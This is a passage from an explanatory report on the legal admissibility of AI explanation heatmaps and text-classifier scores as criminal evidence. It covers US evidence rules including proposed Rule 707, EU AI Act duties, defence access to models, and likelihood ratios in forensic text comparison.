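| Has anyone tested it? | Yes, with mixed results | Only if someone ran it on messages with known answers | The analyst can delete and replace words |
| Is there a known error rate? | No single rate | Yes, if the test messages resemble the case | Only the rate for similar messages |
| Do standards control its use? | None settles the baseline, path or score | The agency needs its own | The analyst needs a plan written in advance |
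| Has it had peer review? | Yes, including critical papers | It needs a separate review | Another analyst can repeat the work |
| Do experts accept it? | As a research tool | Depends on the task | The expert must defend the settings |

The error rate is the hardest question for Integrated Gradients. In the planted-token experiment by Bastings and colleagues, the method missed the single decisive token in 1% to 31% of texts with a mask baseline and in 41% to 71% with a zero baseline. The 1% comes from the most favourable dataset and baseline, so an expert who quoted only that figure would be quoting the best case.

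An agency could measure an error rate on its own kind of text. If it planted a decisive token in 200 messages and Integrated Gradients failed to rank the token first in 12 of them, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. That rate would apply only to a retrained copy of the classifier and to a very simple shortcut. A completeness gap below 1% isn't an error rate, though a lawyer could easily mistake it for 99% accuracy.

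Estimating the classifier's own error rate also requires enough test messages. If it wrongly flags none of 100 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be 3%, because a classifier with that rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). On a phone with 10,000 harmless messages, a 3% rate would mean about 300 false flags.

The standards for choosing an explanation method are also weak. Zocholl and colleagues see no theoretical solution in sight to the disagreement between methods, and they note that practitioners either use several or pick one for its mathematical properties or from personal preference. A cross-examiner would ask which of these the analyst did.

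Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a classifier for attacks on computer networks and explained its output with SHAP. They followed international standards for digital evidence by keeping the original files unaltered, recording a digital fingerprint of each and logging every change. This is also good practice for a shaded message, since the message is the evidence and an analyst made the shading from it.

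However, careful records show only that someone can repeat a calculation. Vela and Pellicer state that explanations must be faithful, reproducible and interpretable, and that SHAP meets all three requirements. Their classifier combines decision trees, for which software can calculate Shapley values exactly. Analysts can't do that for a transformer, and even an exact value measures only what its formula defines. Vela and Pellicer found similar attributions on real and synthetic traffic, which is evidence of consistency but isn't enough to support expert testimony that an attack took place.

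Both sides can cite peer-reviewed research. An expert can cite the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, and the opponent can cite the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, but neither paper examined this agency's classifier.

In states that still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), an older test for scientific evidence, admissibility depends on general acceptance by experts in the field. An agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes two such cases. In *Puloka*, a Washington court considered a video that software had enhanced with AI. In *Weber*, a New York court considered a financial calculation that an expert had checked with Microsoft's Copilot. Both courts found no evidence that experts in the field generally accepted the AI-generated evidence. The judge in *Weber* also put the same question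 to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. Integrated Gradients would be more consistent when repeated with identical settings, but two packages with different defaults could produce different attributions for the same text.

The last requirement of Rule 702 is that the expert reliably apply the method to the facts of the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The gap is too great when an expert concludes from dark shading on the word "cash" that an advertisement is typical of traffickers.

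An investigator has a better chance of meeting the standards with a narrower statement, such as "When I deleted 'pay' and 'photos', the score fell by 1.7, a larger drop than for 63 of the 65 other pairs." The other side can check this by running the classifier, without accepting any theory of attribution. The investigator would then be using Integrated Gradients only to choose which words to test.

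### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but an ordinary witness might also report a program's output. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. The Department of Justice dissented because it thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. The public could comment from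 August 2025 to February 2026.

Commentators disagreed about almost everything, though most found "machine-generated" too broad. A trial lawyers' association worried that the term would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. A few saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

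In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. But the committee decided to consult technology experts before going further, and agreed that it would have to publish the revised draft for comment again. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, took no action.

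The advisory committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for that month on whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes and that the deepfake rule was still an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

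Neither version of the proposed rule binds any court today. The Standing Committee could next take it up on 5 January 2027, a meeting date listed in PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*, a summary of official notices. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule, even if revived, was more than three years from taking effect.

The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. The committee's explanatory note tells judges to consider these matters, among others:

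- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it

Judges can't answer any of these questions from a heatmap. The note also advises them to exclude the output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A heatmap offered by a prosecutor would not be enough, because the note requires an account of how the method leads to a reliable conclusion, and a classifier can rely on exactly the highlighted words and still be wrong half the time. If a system can't be explained, the note's remedy is for an expert to describe its training and present validation studies with a low error rate.

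Bellin prefers to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, so an officer then couldn't simply repeat the classifier's conclusion, although exceptions would let in some AI evidence. The committee doubts that hearsay fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The nearest substitute is to run the program again on altered messages.

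### European Union law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that judge a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

The Act classes many other police systems as high-risk, including those that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk of offending in other ways, or profile people during an investigation. A classifier that flags escort advertisements arguably estimates whether the advertised person is a victim, so it could fall into the first category. A program that sorts messages from a seized phone is harder to place. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people.

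For high-risk systems, the Act creates three duties that a heatmap might seem to meet:

| Duty | What a heatmap offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: users must be able to interpret the output and must get instructions on accuracy and limits | Words that moved the score | Error rates, known failures and suitable uses |
| Article 14: human overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system | Clues to some errors | Training, time and authority to disagree |
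| Article 86: people can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Part of the reason for the score | Who decided, what else they considered and how much the score counted |

Zocholl and colleagues point out that these explanation duties can apply to prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution. A heatmap might even work against Article 14, because in several experiments explanations raised people's trust without improving their decisions.

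The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An officer's choice to read one advertisement before another would be unlikely to qualify. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and police can withhold information from a suspect to protect an investigation. Police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

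These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police systems, as The National Law Review reported.

Article 11 of the older Law Enforcement Directive (2016), which already applies, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. The directive's introductory text also mentions an explanation of the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes a right to information about a decision's "logic", but the directive's provisions on access to personal data do not.

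The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted the GDPR in two cases about credit scores. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21), it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Zocholl and colleagues infer that the rules still apply to a police system when a human has only minimal input. The court didn't interpret the police directive in that ruling, but an agency whose officers accept nearly every flag should expect the same argument.

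The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) is more specific about explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which of her data had been used and how, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For a text classifier, the table of word substitutions is closer to such an explanation than a heatmap is. A person can contest a statement such as "With 'invoice' in place of 'photos', the probability falls from 92% to 57%." The company also couldn't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, because a court or regulator must be able to see the information and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

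The Court was more sceptical of opaque systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about the screening of airline passengers. The law there required criteria fixed in advance, and the Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review. It added that opacity could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The ruling is not a general ban on transformers, because a classifier with frozen weights doesn't change its own criteria. But a heatmap doesn't resolve the concern about remedies, since it depends on the choice of baseline.

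### What the defence needs to inspect

A defence expert who receives only a picture of a shaded message can't tell whether the analyst tried four baselines and kept one. Besides the analyst's record of the settings, the expert needs:

- the exact model weights, tokenizer and code, including any cleaning of the text
- the original message, with its emojis and spelling intact
- the test messages, their labels and the rules for assigning them
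- a log of every run on the message, including those that the analyst discarded

Access to the model itself matters most, because it lets the expert change "or" to "and", test messages in the defendant's dialect and recalculate the error rates for people who write like the defendant. If the classifier flagged 2% of harmless messages overall but 8% of those by second-language writers, the overall figure would understate such a defendant's risk of being wrongly flagged by a factor of four.

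US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and the rules of criminal procedure require disclosure of tests and expert opinions. Courts vary in how much disclosure they require for software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to let the defence examine the source code of its DNA analysis program under a confidentiality order. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, even though its maker kept the calculation secret, but required warnings about the program's limits. *Loomis* was about sentencing, and evidence used to prove guilt should have to meet a higher standard.

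Training data can contain victims' private messages, which justifies restricting the defence's access but not refusing it entirely. A court can have the defence run its tests on a secure computer, or appoint an independent examiner. The agency must also keep a frozen copy of the model, because if a vendor updates its online service before the trial, it may be impossible to reproduce the score that led to the arrest.

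Even with access, the experts may disagree, because each side could choose a baseline that suits its case and present its own heatmap. They would do better to agree on the question first and then run the same deletion or substitution tests.

### Interpretable models or validated accuracy?

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that criminal justice should use models that people can follow directly, and that the government should bear the burden of justifying any other kind. A defendant who can see the calculation can find a wrong input or an unfair weight. Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would itself be the model.

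Garrett and Rudin also deny that opaque models are usually more accurate. Research by Dressel and Farid supports them. In 2018 they found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program.

That evidence concerns tables with a few meaningful entries, but the case for simple models is weaker for text. Zocholl and colleagues accept that simple models can match neural networks on simple tasks but expect a gap on noisy data with many dimensions. Word-count models, for example, ignore word order. If the transformer catches 78 of 100 blackmail messages and the word-count model catches only 60 with the same number of false alarms, choosing the simple model means missing 18 more victims.

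A common reply is that people need proof that a high-stakes tool works. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019, noting that doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown their effects, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Courts already accept fingerprint examiners, who can't fully explain how they recognise a match. In a 2011 study, 169 examiners compared prints with known answers and wrongly matched different fingers in about 0.1% of comparisons.

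But defendants can't learn from an average whether the system made a mistake in their own case. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found an error in his COMPAS questionnaire after the state had refused him parole. He couldn't show how much the error mattered, because the company kept the weights secret. Either a transparent formula or permission to rerun COMPAS with the corrected answer would have let him find out. Access to the model can therefore provide much of what Garrett and Rudin want, even if the model isn't simple.

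An interpretable model doesn't fix bad labels either. A word-count model trained on the trafficking project's proxy labels would also have given higher scores for phone numbers. Its answers would have been just as wrong, although the fault would have been easier to spot in its list of weights.

For sorting leads, an agency can reasonably choose the model with fewer errors. For a search, an arrest or a trial, it should use an interpretable model unless the defence can run the opaque one and tests on similar cases show that it is clearly more accurate. Neither side of this debate has reason to accept an opaque model that comes with a heatmap but no such tests.

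### Likelihood ratios in forensic text comparison

Forensic text comparison helps a court decide whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, and its recent methods report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio. Let $E$ be the measured similarity between a threatening message and the suspect's known writing:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{the suspect wrote it})}{P(E \mid \text{someone else wrote it})}$$

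If a similarity this high occurs in 30% of same-author pairs and 0.5% of different-author pairs, the ratio is 60, meaning the similarity is 60 times more probable if the suspect wrote the message than if someone else did. The ratio is not the odds that the suspect is the author, because those also depend on how many other people could have written the message. If 1,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have written it, the odds for the suspect rise from 1:999 to 60:999, a probability of about 6%. The expert reports the ratio and leaves the starting odds to the court, which knows the other evidence.

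An analyst can treat the blackmail classifier's score in the same way. In its invented test, 31 of the 100 blackmail messages scored between 2 and 3, as did 9 of the 1,900 others:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{31/100}{9/1900} \approx 65$$

In the test set, 1 message in 20 was blackmail, so a likelihood ratio of 65 gives a 78% probability that a message is blackmail. If only 1 in 500 messages on the suspect's phone is blackmail, the same ratio gives about 12%. An attribution of 0.9 for "photos" can't be converted into a probability this way, because nobody has compared how often it occurs in blackmail and in other messages.

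Researchers can also measure how good a system's ratios are. They run it on pairs of texts with known authors and calculate a cost:

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}} = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\log_2\!\left(1+\mathrm{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ same-author pairs and the second the $N_d$ different-author pairs. The penalty for a ratio of 100 is about 0.01 for a same-author pair but 6.7 for a different-author pair, so confident mistakes raise the overall score sharply. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence, has an overall score of 1.

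Shunichi Ishihara tested such a system in 2017 on the chat logs of 115 sexual predators. With samples of 1,500 words, it reached a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.15. It also produced some unrealistically strong likelihood ratios, which Ishihara reported as a problem. Ishihara and colleagues later argued that validation must use relevant data and reproduce the conditions of the case, such as a difference in topic between the texts. The 2017 result is therefore weak evidence that the system would work on a 12-word threat.

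A court can see what a likelihood ratio means and how often such ratios have been misleading, even when the system that produced it is as opaque as any transformer. The ratio still depends on which other authors the researchers chose for comparison. Saxena's classifier for linking vendors could produce such ratios if someone tested it on accounts whose owners are known from evidence other than phone numbers.

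Highlights could also have a likelihood ratio. If similar highlights occur in 90% of correct links and 60% of incorrect ones, as in the earlier invented example, the ratio is only 1.5. An expert couldn't simply multiply it by the ratio for the classifier's score, because both come from the same classifier applied to the same texts.
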